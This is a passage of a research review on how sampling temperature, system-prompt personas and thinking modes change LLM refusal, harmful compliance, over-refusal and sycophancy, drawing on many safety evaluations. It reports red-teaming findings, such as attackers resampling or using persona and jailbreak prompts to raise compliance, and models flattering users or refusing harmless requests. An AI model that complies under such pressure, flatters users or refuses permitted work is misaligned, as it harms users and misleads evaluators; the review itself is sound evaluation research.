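For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also measured how often a single run matches the majority label of all five runs at the same temperature. The rate was 98.7% at T = 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at T = 1. This rate is equivalent to the stability index, because the chance that a randomly chosen run carries the most common label equals the share of runs that carry it. The figures differ slightly from Llama's mean index (0.985 at T = 0 and 0.926 at T = 1) because Larsen used a different grader for each set.

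Comparing single runs with the majority label also overstates their reliability, because the run under test is one of the five that determine the majority. Suppose a request is equally likely to produce a refusal or compliance. A sixth run would match the majority of the first five half the time, but a run chosen at random from those five would match it 69% of the time.

### Less compliance at the highest temperature

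Compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%, although flips were most common there in three of the four models. The labels Larsen reports for each model imply an average compliance rate of about 6% over all temperatures, so the lower three must have averaged about 7%. A tester who looked only at compliance would pick T = 1 as the safest setting, even though the model's response to a particular request is least predictable there.

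Larsen suggests that at T = 1 the models may have produced less coherent answers that did not engage with the request. Sampling at a higher temperature could also lower compliance without making answers less coherent. Suppose a model favours refusal by 8 logits on 93% of requests and favours compliance by only 1 logit on the other 7%. Greedy decoding gives a compliance rate of 7%. At T = 1 the model still refuses almost all of the first group, but it complies with requests in the second group only 73% of the time, so the overall rate drops to 5.1%. Larsen's data fit this explanation in one respect, because within each model the requests with higher compliance rates were less stable.

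The size of the fall is harder to explain this way. In the two-option formula, an item that leans towards compliance always keeps at least a 50% chance of compliance, so the total cannot fall below half its greedy value. The fall from about 7% to 3.0% seems to pass that limit. Larsen's third label, partial, lowers the limit to a third of the greedy value, but most of the compliant items would then have to be close to a three-way tie.

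Incoherence is plausible because Larsen switched off top-p and top-k, so the software could draw any token in the vocabulary, however unlikely. Longer answers have more chances to include such a token. If each token has a 0.1% chance of making the text incoherent, this would happen to a 30-token refusal 3% of the time and to a 500-token set of instructions 39% of the time. Incoherence would therefore remove compliant answers and leave most refusals intact.

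Other experiments found little sign of such a collapse at T = 1. In Renze and Guven's experiment, GPT-3.5 kept its accuracy on exam questions up to that temperature. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) raised the temperature of OLMo-3-7B, another small open model, while holding top-p at 0.9. Up to T = 1, the share of unsafe answers stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% on one set of harmful requests and between 5.2% and 6.4% on another. At T = 1.3 the shares rose to 8.3% and 14.1%. At T = 1.6 the model no longer fulfilled any request in the first set, which the paper attributes to degenerate text. However, Larsen had left in the unlikely tokens that this top-p setting removed, so his models could have become incoherent at lower temperatures.

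Larsen's rubric has no label for incoherent answers, so the grader had to put them into one of the three classes. A fourth label would show whether compliance at T = 1 turned into refusals, partial answers or nonsense. Without that count, the 3.0% is poor evidence that a higher temperature makes these models safer.

### The part played by the grader and the choice of requests

Larsen used two graders to label the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The share of requests that flipped across the 20 runs was 32% with Llama 3.1 70B as the grader and 27.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because the answers were the same, the gap of almost 5 points comes entirely from the labelling.

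Llama 70B and Claude Haiku both graded the answers of two models and agreed on 89.1% of labels. Refusals were so common that chance alone would produce about 71% agreement, so kappa was only 0.62. The graders disagreed most about compliant answers, which matter most for safety. Of the 3,453 answers that at least one grader called compliant, both called only 41% compliant. The compliance rate was 5.6% when Llama 70B graded the answers and 8.3% when Claude Haiku did. Changing the grader can therefore alter a compliance rate nearly as much as changing the temperature.

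The grader, Claude Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1 and sometimes gave different labels to identical text. At T = 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, and the grader gave mixed labels on 9 of these requests (5.8%), so at least 9 of the model's 81 flips at T = 0 came from the grader. If the same rate held for all 876 requests, the grader would account for about 51 of the 81 flips. This estimate is rough because requests with identical answers may be easier or harder to label than the rest. When Llama's answers were identical, the grader gave mixed labels on only 1 request in 643.

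Many requests flipped only between the partial label and one of the other two. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests flipped with three labels. The rate fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance and to 11.4% when he counted them as refusals. The last figure covers requests whose answers moved between full compliance and something less. It is the closest to the usual meaning of an unsafe answer and is less than half the headline rate.

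The flip rate also depends on the mix of requests. Larsen sorted the requests into 12 categories by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The copyright requests had a compliance rate of 45.9%. A set with fewer of them would have produced a much lower flip rate, so the overall figure is not a reliable guide to requests about weapons or self-harm.

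The percentages for the keyword categories deserve some caution because they imply 132 unstable requests in copyright, hacking and misinformation alone, while the overall rate for Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama grader implies only 125 in the whole set. Either some requests belong to two categories or the figures come from different sets of labels.

Larsen also warns that an attacker could repeat a request until a model complies. In 454 of the 3,504 pairings of a request with a model, at least one answer was compliant. Among these, the median expected number of attempts needed to get a compliant answer was 2. But a median of 2 means that in half of those pairings the model complied at least half the time. An attacker would need few repeats in these cases, and a single-run test would often have found the problem.

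### How a total can stay the same while items flip

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, reached the more reassuring conclusion that random sampling generally had a negligible effect. Their test has 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 topics, and they ran it on more than 50 models, mostly once per instruction at T = 0.7. When they repeated the whole test three times on 26 open models, the totals hardly changed.

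This is compatible with what Larsen found, as an example with 440 instructions shows. Suppose the model is equally likely to refuse or comply on 88 of them, a fifth of the test, and always gives the same label on the rest. About 44 instructions, one in ten, will change label between one run and the next, but roughly as many will move towards compliance as away from it, so the published total would look steady. Its standard deviation is the square root of 88 × 0.25, or 4.7 instructions, which is 1.1 percentage points.

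Xie and colleagues also compared T = 0.7 with greedy decoding on six models:

| Share of unsafe instructions fulfilled | Greedy | T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The differences are small, but the higher temperature lowered compliance in the four models that mostly refused and raised it in the two that mostly complied. The formula would predict the opposite if every decision were equally firm. If a model's less common decisions were less firm, that would explain the pattern and could also explain part of the fall in Larsen's experiment. Six models are too few to establish this, and the largest difference is uncertain because Vicuna scores 0.35 at T = 0.7 elsewhere in the same paper.

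Results can still differ between runs at temperature 0. In the OLMo experiment, two greedy runs of the same model on the SORRY-Bench instructions gave unsafe rates of 3.9% and 3.0%. This gap of 0.9 points is almost as wide as the whole range of results from T = 0 to T = 1.

The best direct evidence that results for individual prompts can change while the average stays steady comes from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They gave 100 malicious prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding configurations, and collected 49 answers per prompt in each configuration. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the chance that at least one of the 49 attempts would succeed rose with temperature. The probability of success fell for many prompts, while for others it rose from almost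 zero to slightly higher. These small increases matter over many attempts, because a prompt with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49.

This result changes the meaning of a much-cited 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues, who reported that varying the decoding settings was a very effective attack on open models. Their attack succeeded 89% of the time on one Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for a rival method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Huang's method drew 392 answers per prompt and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the rival method got a single answer. They attribute the higher success rate to the combination of varied answers and many attempts, not to the decoding settings alone.

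Testers still cite Huang's finding as a reason to fix the temperature at 0. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a test of 18 models in Bengali, does this to separate the model's decision from sampling noise. Fixing the temperature is a reasonable way to compare prompts, although it can hide occasional compliance. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a failure rate of about 5.5% even at T = 0, and harmful answers at every temperature it tried.

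### Refusals at a temperature of 2

Very high temperatures used to produce nonsense, but newer sampling methods keep the text readable by discarding unlikely tokens. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) used such methods to test refusals at T = 2 on seven open models, with 2,650 prompts and ten seeds. They retested each model on the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding. An average of 91.9% of the new answers were still coherent refusals, and the lowest result for any model and test set was 84%.

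Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the originally refused prompts received at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples, so incoherence cannot account for all the refusals lost at high temperatures. However, some of the prompts were harmless ones that a model had refused by mistake, and for those a lost refusal is an improvement.

Howard and colleagues also found that, under greedy decoding, Qwen 2.5 7B began 87 of its 91 refusals of harmful prompts in one test set with the same apology. At T = 2, 43% of its answers to the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, yet more than 90% of its refusals remained refusals. Most answers that departed from the standard opening must therefore have refused in other words. The two-option formula, in which one token decides whether the model refuses, exaggerates how easily temperature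 turns a refusal into compliance.

The experiment gives no reason to expect the same risk at ordinary settings. Howard and colleagues chose high temperatures because they wanted to protect refusals there. Their method first generates the start of a greedy answer. If that is a refusal, the method returns the greedy answer; otherwise it discards it and samples at the high temperature. This raised the average share of preserved refusals to 98.3%.

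### Small reasoning models

Some small reasoning models, which generate thinking before they answer, became less safe as the temperature rose. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, DeepSeek's R1-7B. The share of requests it answered safely all five times fell from 30% to less than 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p or top-k had no significant effect.

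Because this measure requires all five answers to be safe, it depends on how consistently a model answers each request as well as on how often its answers are safe. Suppose a model gives safe answers 30% of the time on average. If it is always safe on the same 30% of requests, it scores 30%. If it instead has a 60% chance of a safe answer on half the requests and no chance on the others, it scores 3.9%. The fall that Jiang and colleagues measured could therefore come partly from less consistent answers, even if the average answer was no more harmful. Their main results for R1-7B are consistent with this. On one set of harmful requests, 36.4% of its greedy answers were safe, compared with 35.3% at T = 0.6 on a smaller sample of the same set, but only 15.0% of the requests in that sample received five safe answers.

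A later experiment found that temperature also affected the average. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested two small reasoning models after extra safety training. The attack success rate generally rose with temperature, and on a set of jailbreak prompts it rose sharply at temperatures above 0.8. Higher top-p and top-k values also raised it, but by less.

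These results seem to conflict with Larsen's finding that compliance was lowest at T = 1. The type of request may explain the difference. Larsen used direct requests, most of which his models refused firmly. With jailbreak prompts, there are probably more items on which refusal is only slightly more likely than compliance, and models comply with those more often as the temperature rises. Testing both kinds of request on the same models could check this.

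### Temperature and problem solving

There is equally little evidence that changing the temperature improves accuracy. In Renze and Guven's largest comparison, GPT-3.5 answered 1,000 exam questions at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, and the differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.403). Their test, like those in the supplement study, did not account for the same questions being used each time, so it could have missed a small, consistent effect. But the result makes a large effect on GPT-3.5's average accuracy unlikely.

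In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) argue that reasoning models are different. They tested Grok-4.1 on 39 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, using two prompts, each with thinking on and off. The model answered each problem once in each configuration, which gave 156 answers per temperature. It got 49 right at T = 0, 50 at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 46 at T = 1.

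Those differences are no larger than noise. The largest gap is 4 answers, or 2.6 percentage points, and the standard error of a difference between two such scores is about 5 points if the answers are independent. Pairing the answers by problem does not make the largest gap statistically significant. Even if only four answers changed between the two temperatures, all in the same direction, an exact paired test would give p = 0.125.

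Salah and Muneer's recommendations are based on even smaller numbers. They advise a temperature of 0.4 to 0.7 with a plain prompt, because this solved 23 of the 39 problems with thinking on, compared with 21 at T = 0. They also report that thinking multiplied the number of correct answers by 6 at a temperature of 0 and by 14.3 at a temperature of 1. The ratio grew because the number without thinking fell from 7 to 3, while the number with thinking rose only from 42 to 43 out of 78. Salah and Muneer also reached the model through OpenRouter, which ignores the temperature setting without warning for at least one other model, so anyone repeating the experiment should first confirm that the setting took effect.

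The best temperature for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, may vary by model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested temperatures between 0.55 and 1.15 and found that one model succeeded most often at around 0.85 to 1, while another did best at 0.55. The two models also had different top-p and top-k settings, so temperature may not explain the difference.

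### Models with a fixed temperature

Testers cannot run these comparisons on every model. In 2024, Xie and colleagues had to test OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at a temperature of 1 because they could not change it through the developers' interface. Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts a temperature setting. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen controls the decoding and can still adjust the temperature. This is one reason the evidence on refusals comes mostly from small open models.

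A comparison of several companies' models may therefore mix temperatures. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), a safety test of 14 models, set the temperature to 0 wherever it could. For models without that control it used the defaults, which it describes as deterministic or low in randomness. That description would not have fitted o1-preview, whose default was 1. If a model's temperature is fixed at 1, a tester can still repeat each request and count the flips, but the fair comparison is with other models' results at temperature 1. Comparing it with their results at temperature 0 could make the model look less consistent only because it had to sample.

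## The same model under different system prompts

A system prompt changes a model's probabilities, whereas temperature changes how the software draws from them. Because every token of the answer depends on the system prompt, an instruction to be orderly, or to act as a tutor, can affect refusals even if it doesn't mention safety. For example, a model told to act as a diligent worker may be more likely to open with the first step of a task than with an apology, and the rest of the answer continues from that opening.

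The effect of a role instruction depends on how firmly the model would otherwise refuse. In the simplified case where one token decides, suppose the instruction moves the balance by 3 logits towards compliance. If refusal led by 8 logits, it still leads by 5, and greedy decoding still produces a refusal. If refusal led by only 1, compliance now leads by 2, and the output changes to compliance. At T = 1, the chance of compliance rises from 0.03% to 0.7% on the first request and from 27% to 88% on the second. Whether the instruction looks harmless or dangerous would therefore depend on whether the test used blunt or borderline requests.

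### Five personalities and a default

Park and colleagues measured the effect on seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They ran each model in a default state and under five system prompts, each describing a person high in one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They used 50 harmful requests, both in plain form and with three kinds of jailbreak prompts. They prepared the jailbreak prompts against the default state, reused them unchanged in the other states and kept the temperature at 0.

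The plain requests succeeded 0% of the time in every state. Under adversarial pressure the states differed, as these results for one of the three kinds of input show:

| Harmful requests fulfilled | Default | Lowest of the five personalities | Highest of the five personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 10% | 58% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 72% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 38% | 86% |
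| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 90% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 94% | 98% |

The conscientiousness prompt raised the count in the first row from 1 request to 29. This increase is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of 50 requests, and on a wider set of 520 the same prompt raised the rate from 1.5% to 53.9%. With another kind of input, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% in the default state to 2% under the agreeableness prompt.

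In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and adversarial input, at least one personality had a higher rate than the default. A tester who runs only the default will therefore usually miss the worst state, even with only six states. The count does not show that the default is unusually safe, because if each state were equally likely to have the highest rate, one of the five personalities would have it in five sixths of the combinations, or 17.5 out of 21. In nine of the 18 cases, the excess was 4 points or less, which is one or two requests. In 12 of the 21 combinations, at least one personality had a lower rate than the default.

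### When every state scores zero

The plain requests could not show differences between modes because every mode had a perfect score of zero on them. A tester who used only those requests might have wrongly concluded that system prompts do not affect safety. No successes in 50 requests is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% on similar requests. Adversarial pressure brings more requests close to the point where the model is about equally likely to refuse or comply, so a change of state can alter the label. The narrow ranges for Mistral and Vicuna suggest that too much pressure hides the differences again.

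The choice of requests matters as much as the pressure. With the same kind of adversarial input, Llama 2 7B, the model that went from 2% to 58%, scored 0% in all six states on two other sets of harmful requests. For those sets, Park and colleagues used a cruder grader, which counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Checked against human labels, it wrongly counted 53% of the failures as successes. Since its errors mostly inflate the rate, the zeros are probably genuine. The 56-point rise is therefore a result for one model, one kind of input and one set of requests.

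Recent models often score at the top of the scale without any pressure. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) examined whether an earlier dialogue changes how safely a model answers. It left Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of one comparison because both scored at the ceiling with and without the dialogue. This was sensible, because their unchanged scores could have suggested that context did not affect these models, when the test was too easy for them.

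### No persona was safer throughout

With the adversarial input in the table, all five personality prompts raised Llama 2 7B's rate and lowered Llama 3 8B's. Ordinary job roles had equally inconsistent effects. Park and colleagues tested 15 role prompts from a public collection on the two Llama 2 models. The larger model's rate, 14% by default, ranged from 4% in the performance engineer role to 64% in the philosophy tutor role. The smaller model's rate rose in every role, from 2% to between 10% and 86%.

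The performance engineer role made one model safer and the other less safe, raising its rate from 2% to 20%. Across all 15 roles, the correlation between the two models' rates is about −0.1, so a developer who knew which roles were risky for one model would have learned almost nothing about which were risky for the other, even though both belong to the same family.

Small changes in wording also affect the results. The researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each personality prompt and tested them on Llama 2 13B. On average, openness still had the highest rate and agreeableness the lowest. However, the original agreeableness prompt had reduced the rate from 14% to 6%, while its ten paraphrases averaged 18.4%. Anyone using the original prompt as a safety measure could have lost the benefit by editing its style.

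The effect of a prompt also depends on temperature. On Llama 2 7B, the default rate for the input in the table rose from 2% at T = 0 to 20% at T = 1, and the gaps between states narrowed. With a different kind of input, the gaps widened as the temperature rose. A difference between system prompts measured at temperature 0 is therefore a poor estimate of the difference in a product that samples at temperature 1.

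A persona can also increase both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found both effects at the start of a conversation when it compared models with an assigned persona to models without one. Greater permissiveness alone doesn't explain this result, because it should have reduced refusals of harmless requests. Over long dialogues, compliance with harmful requests moved back towards the level without a persona, so results from the start of a conversation may not hold later.

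### What the internal evidence shows

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results gives a score, the text's position along one direction inside the model. Park and colleagues took Llama 2 13B's list for the last token before the answer and fitted weights that separated successful adversarial inputs from failed ones. They then averaged the scores in each state. States with higher averages had higher success rates, with a correlation of 0.94.

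Part of that correlation is built in, because the weights were fitted to the same outcomes that make up the success rates. If the score separates successes from failures well, a state with more successes will tend to have a higher average score. Applying the weights from the personality prompts to the 15 job roles is a fairer test. The correlation there was 0.61, so the score accounts for about 37% of the variance in success between roles.

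This is evidence that the different prompts put the model in measurably different internal states before it generates the first word, and that these states help predict whether it will refuse. It does not show that the position along this direction causes the refusal, and Park and colleagues do not claim that it does. The prompt may change something else, such as the expected format of the answer, that affects both the score and the outcome. Researchers could test causation by shifting the internal numbers along the direction, without changing the prompt, and checking whether refusals change.

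Changing a model's internals can also have quite different results from giving it an instruction, so findings from one method may not apply to the other. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compared the two on Llama 3.1 8B. A conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest when described in a prompt, but it had the highest rate of unsafe answers when imposed by altering the model's internal numbers as it ran.

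### Tests of more recent models

The seven models in the personality experiment are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so newer and larger ones may react less. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each model tools for querying records in fields such as finance and law, then requested data that it should not access. The system prompt ended with a safety reminder, an instruction to use the tools early and often, or neither. Across these three versions, the share of runs in which the model attempted a forbidden tool call varied by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and 57 in the most sensitive.

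Those ranges include the effect of the safety reminder, which is meant to change behaviour. Comparing the plain prompt with the one that adds an instruction about tools is a closer test of how ordinary wording affects behaviour. Of 18 pairwise comparisons, 16 were statistically significant. Six of the 18 compared these two prompts, so at least four of those six were significant.

This is weaker evidence about harmless-looking prompts than it seems. In most of the fields, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so an instruction to call tools freely almost directly encourages the behaviour that the test measures, while a tutor role does not. Cartagena and Teixeira also treated repeated runs of the same scenarios as independent, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.

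Other results suggest smaller effects. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests for problems caused by a chatbot's long-term memories, replaced a ChatGPT-style system prompt with Claude-style and Gemini-style ones and found no systematic change on 50 samples. On one measure, GPT-5.2 scored 0.58 with all three prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.00 with all three, but a score at the end of the scale can hide differences. The three prompts were also all general instructions for an assistant, so they were more alike than prompts for a philosophy tutor and a performance engineer.

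Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 16 models 15 personas that differed in gender, race, religion or disability, and counted refusals of harmless classification tasks. Personas changed refusal rates less in more capable models, and they suggest that earlier work overestimated the effect. They tested only over-refusal. A capable model whose persona doesn't affect its refusals of harmless tasks could still comply with adversarial requests more often in some roles, so the personality experiment needs repeating on current models.

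### Warm and agreeable tones

A tone setting can change the accuracy of answers to ordinary questions, with no harmful request involved. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four system prompts. One put accuracy before agreement, and the default added no instructions about tone. A mildly agreeable prompt called for support and gentle disagreement but left room to point out mistakes, while a strongly agreeable one put agreement before accuracy. In this table, each column uses a different set of questions:

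| System prompt | Correct on neutral knowledge questions | Correct after a user repeatedly pushed for another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly agreeable | 53.6% | 8.7% |

A standard knowledge test would have shown no important difference between the four settings. The last row mostly shows that the model followed its instructions. The mildly agreeable prompt is more informative because it lowered the score by 15 points from the default without telling the model to give up correct answers. Naveed and Fain changed tone and agreement together, so their results cannot show the effect of a friendly tone alone.

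Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, come closer to isolating the effect of tone. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them.) They gave three models a system prompt to be warm. The prompt, as printed in their preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), instructs the model to change only its communication style. When users stated a false belief along with their question, errors rose by up to 14 points in Qwen 2.5 32B and 12 points in Llama 3.1 70B. The effect was inconsistent across models and tasks.

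In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues changed the models themselves by fine-tuning five of them on answers rewritten in a warmer tone. This raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points on questions without emotional context or stated beliefs. That average is not comparable with the 14-point maximum for the system prompt, which was measured under harder conditions. Overall, fine-tuning had a larger and more consistent effect than the system prompt. Models fine-tuned on cold, direct answers mostly kept their accuracy, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the increase in errors.

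Unlike a system prompt, which a developer can undo by deleting it, retraining changes a model's behaviour under any prompt. A warm mode could use either method or both, as Microsoft's styles apparently did. The retrained models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a refusal test would not have revealed their loss of accuracy.

The default prompt is not necessarily a neutral baseline for tone. When users told GPT-5.4-mini that they liked a piece of work, its feedback became more positive in 95% of non-tied comparisons under the default prompt, compared with 90–92% under the two agreeable prompts and 65% under the accuracy prompt. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found a similar pattern with personas. In 9 of 13 models, more agreeable personas were more sycophantic, but adopting a persona generally reduced sycophancy compared with the default. Even an agreeable persona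 may therefore be less sycophantic than the default.

A company that chose a setting by users' ratings would not necessarily choose the most accurate one. In Naveed and Fain's study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the chatbot, and those given the accuracy prompt rated it lower for respect and satisfaction than those given any of the other three prompts. Tone can also affect how people use wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants either a warm or a neutral chatbot, each wrong on three of the six questions. Participants agreed with the wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, a difference that an accuracy test would not have shown.

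## Thinking switched on or off, and turned up

When thinking is on, the model adds its own text to the context before it answers, whereas someone else supplies the system prompt. Many developers let users turn this reasoning off or choose how much the model does. Researchers have found that it has small or inconsistent effects on refusals. Its effects on accuracy are sometimes clearer, but the extra waiting time can cancel out the benefit.

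### One model or two

A reasoning model and an ordinary one usually differ in training, and often in size, so comparing them is a poor way to measure what thinking does. Some models can answer with thinking on or off. Their weights, the numbers they learned in training, are the same in both modes, so differences in training cannot explain a difference in the results. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the Qwen-3 family of open models for this reason.

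In some models, switching thinking on lets the model vary how much reasoning it generates, and the amount can be zero. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, switched thinking on for Claude Haiku 5.5, but some of its answers contained no thinking tokens. Comparing on with off therefore measures the effect of allowing the model to think, which may be smaller than the effect of thinking itself.

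Tests of ChatGPT's Instant and Thinking options are harder to interpret. OpenAI began using one model for Instant and the deeper settings in August 2026, so earlier tests may have compared two models. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking as modes of the same model. Its answers were collected from the ChatGPT website between December 2025 and February 2026. The website displayed only the labels, and OpenAI did not disclose the temperature, system instructions or amount of reasoning behind either one. The results are a fair comparison of two options a student could choose, but thinking is only one possible reason for any difference between them.

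The API usually makes the switch explicit, though it can still be unclear which model was tested. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 with reasoning on and off, but cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Instant for both settings.

### Harmful and harmless requests together

Developers have hoped that thinking would help a model recognise both disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that sound alarming. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this on four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones that models often refuse by mistake. For each request, they collected 32 answers with thinking and 32 without. Four classifiers labelled every answer as a refusal or as compliance, and each request took the majority label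 of its 32 answers in each mode.

Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same majority label in both settings, depending on the model and the set of requests. None of the four models improved on both sets. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi tended to comply with more of the harmful requests and refuse fewer of the harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

Scores can move in this way without any change in how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose refusal leads by 1 logit on every harmful request and compliance leads by 1 logit on every harmless one. At T = 1, the model complies with 27% of the harmful requests and refuses 27% of the harmless ones. If thinking moves every request 1 logit towards compliance, harmful compliance rises to 50% and over-refusal falls to 12%. If thinking instead improves the model's judgement and both leads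 grow to 2 logits, both error rates fall to 12%. Three of the models resembled the first case, GPT-OSS-20B shifted towards refusal instead, and none resembled the second case, in which both error rates fall.

Thinking made GPT-OSS-20B safer on harmful requests but worse on harmless ones. It had the opposite effect on the other three models, so testing with only one kind of request would have been misleading for all four.

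Some of the changed labels are probably due to chance. If a model refuses a request half the time in both settings, two sets of 32 answers will have different majorities about half the time. Collecting a second set of answers in the same setting would show how many changes to expect by chance. The majority rule also does not detect some large changes, such as a rise in the refusal rate from 5% to 40%. Ri and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with two more sensitive measures, one that counted every shift in the refusal rate and one that averaged the size of the shifts. Phi became a mild exception, but the overall result was the same.

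The "off" setting in this comparison cut the reasoning to zero length. A model's developer may never have offered such a setting or trained the model to work without reasoning, so the comparison shows what reasoning contributes in that model, but not necessarily what a user would see after switching reasoning off.

More thinking changed behaviour in the same direction as switching thinking on. Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning short at various fractions of its natural length and made the model answer from there. They also extended the reasoning past its natural end by blocking the token that closes it. As the reasoning approached its natural length, GPT-OSS-20B generally complied with fewer harmful requests and refused more harmless ones, while the other models tended to comply more with both. Extending the reasoning further had little effect.

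Changing the content of the reasoning produced the same trade-off. When the researchers inserted "Let's think about safety first" at the start of Olmo's reasoning, its compliance with harmful requests fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 21.2% to 49.1%.

### How much of the decision the reasoning makes

Labels may stay the same because the outcome is mostly fixed before the reasoning starts. To test this, Ri and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's internal representation of the first thinking token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. The classifier scored a request that ended in refusal above one that ended in compliance 84% to 95% of the time. The token's text alone predicted the outcome barely better than chance.

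This result is weaker evidence against thinking than it first appears. The model has processed the whole request by the first thinking token, and the request's topic probably predicts refusal well. The control with the token's text rules out the first word as the explanation, but not the topic. Refusal could therefore be predictable at that point even if the thinking that follows influences it.

Cutting off the reasoning partway is closer to a causal test. The researchers took eight chains of reasoning for each request, stopped them after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their length, and generated eight final answers from each stopping point. If q is the share of refusals among those eight, the disagreement is

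4q(1 − q)

which is 0 when all eight answers have the same label and 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 for every model even after only 20% of the reasoning. A model that split about 95 to 5 at every stopping point would score about 0.2.

Early reasoning therefore largely determines how the model answers from that point. But the disagreement score does not rule out an effect from the remaining 80% of the reasoning. A model that always complied when stopped at 20% and always refused after finishing would score zero at both points.

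Ri and colleagues also looked for passages that seem to show deliberation. Other models labelled each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning chains contained at least one switch between refusal and compliance. For each switch, the researchers generated 100 answers from just before and 100 from just after it. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate.

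A sample of 100 answers on each side can miss moderate effects, such as a rise in refusals from 50% to 60%. But about three quarters of the switches occurred where at least 95% of the answers already had the same label, so the text appeared to reconsider a decision that was unlikely to change. Of the switches with a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the answers in the direction the text suggested. The reasoning can change the outcome, but a passage that reads like careful deliberation is poor evidence that it did.

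### Different results for the same model

Gao and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about some of the Qwen-3 models. They gave the models 1,128 harmful requests, spread evenly across six categories and three levels of severity. A grading model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for risk and, separately, for how practicable it was. The researchers identified refusals by searching the answers for standard phrases. In the mid-sized models, thinking made answers less risky and less practicable and produced more refusals. It increased risk in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion).

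Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal in the largest model to an "always-help" tendency, in which the model treats a malicious aim as a reasonable premise and works out how to achieve it. This describes the answers more than it explains them. The study included only one model of that size, and models of different sizes may also differ in training. The largest model is also a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token. But a 30-billion-parameter model with the same design had the best overall safety score of the 19 reasoning models in the study, so the design alone cannot be the cause.

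Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each model, once with thinking and once without, and found almost no difference in the number of answers that did not deliver what the user had asked for.

| Requests not fulfilled, out of 200 | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 170 |
| GPT-5.3 | 175 | 177 |
| Qwen3-8B | 136 | 134 |
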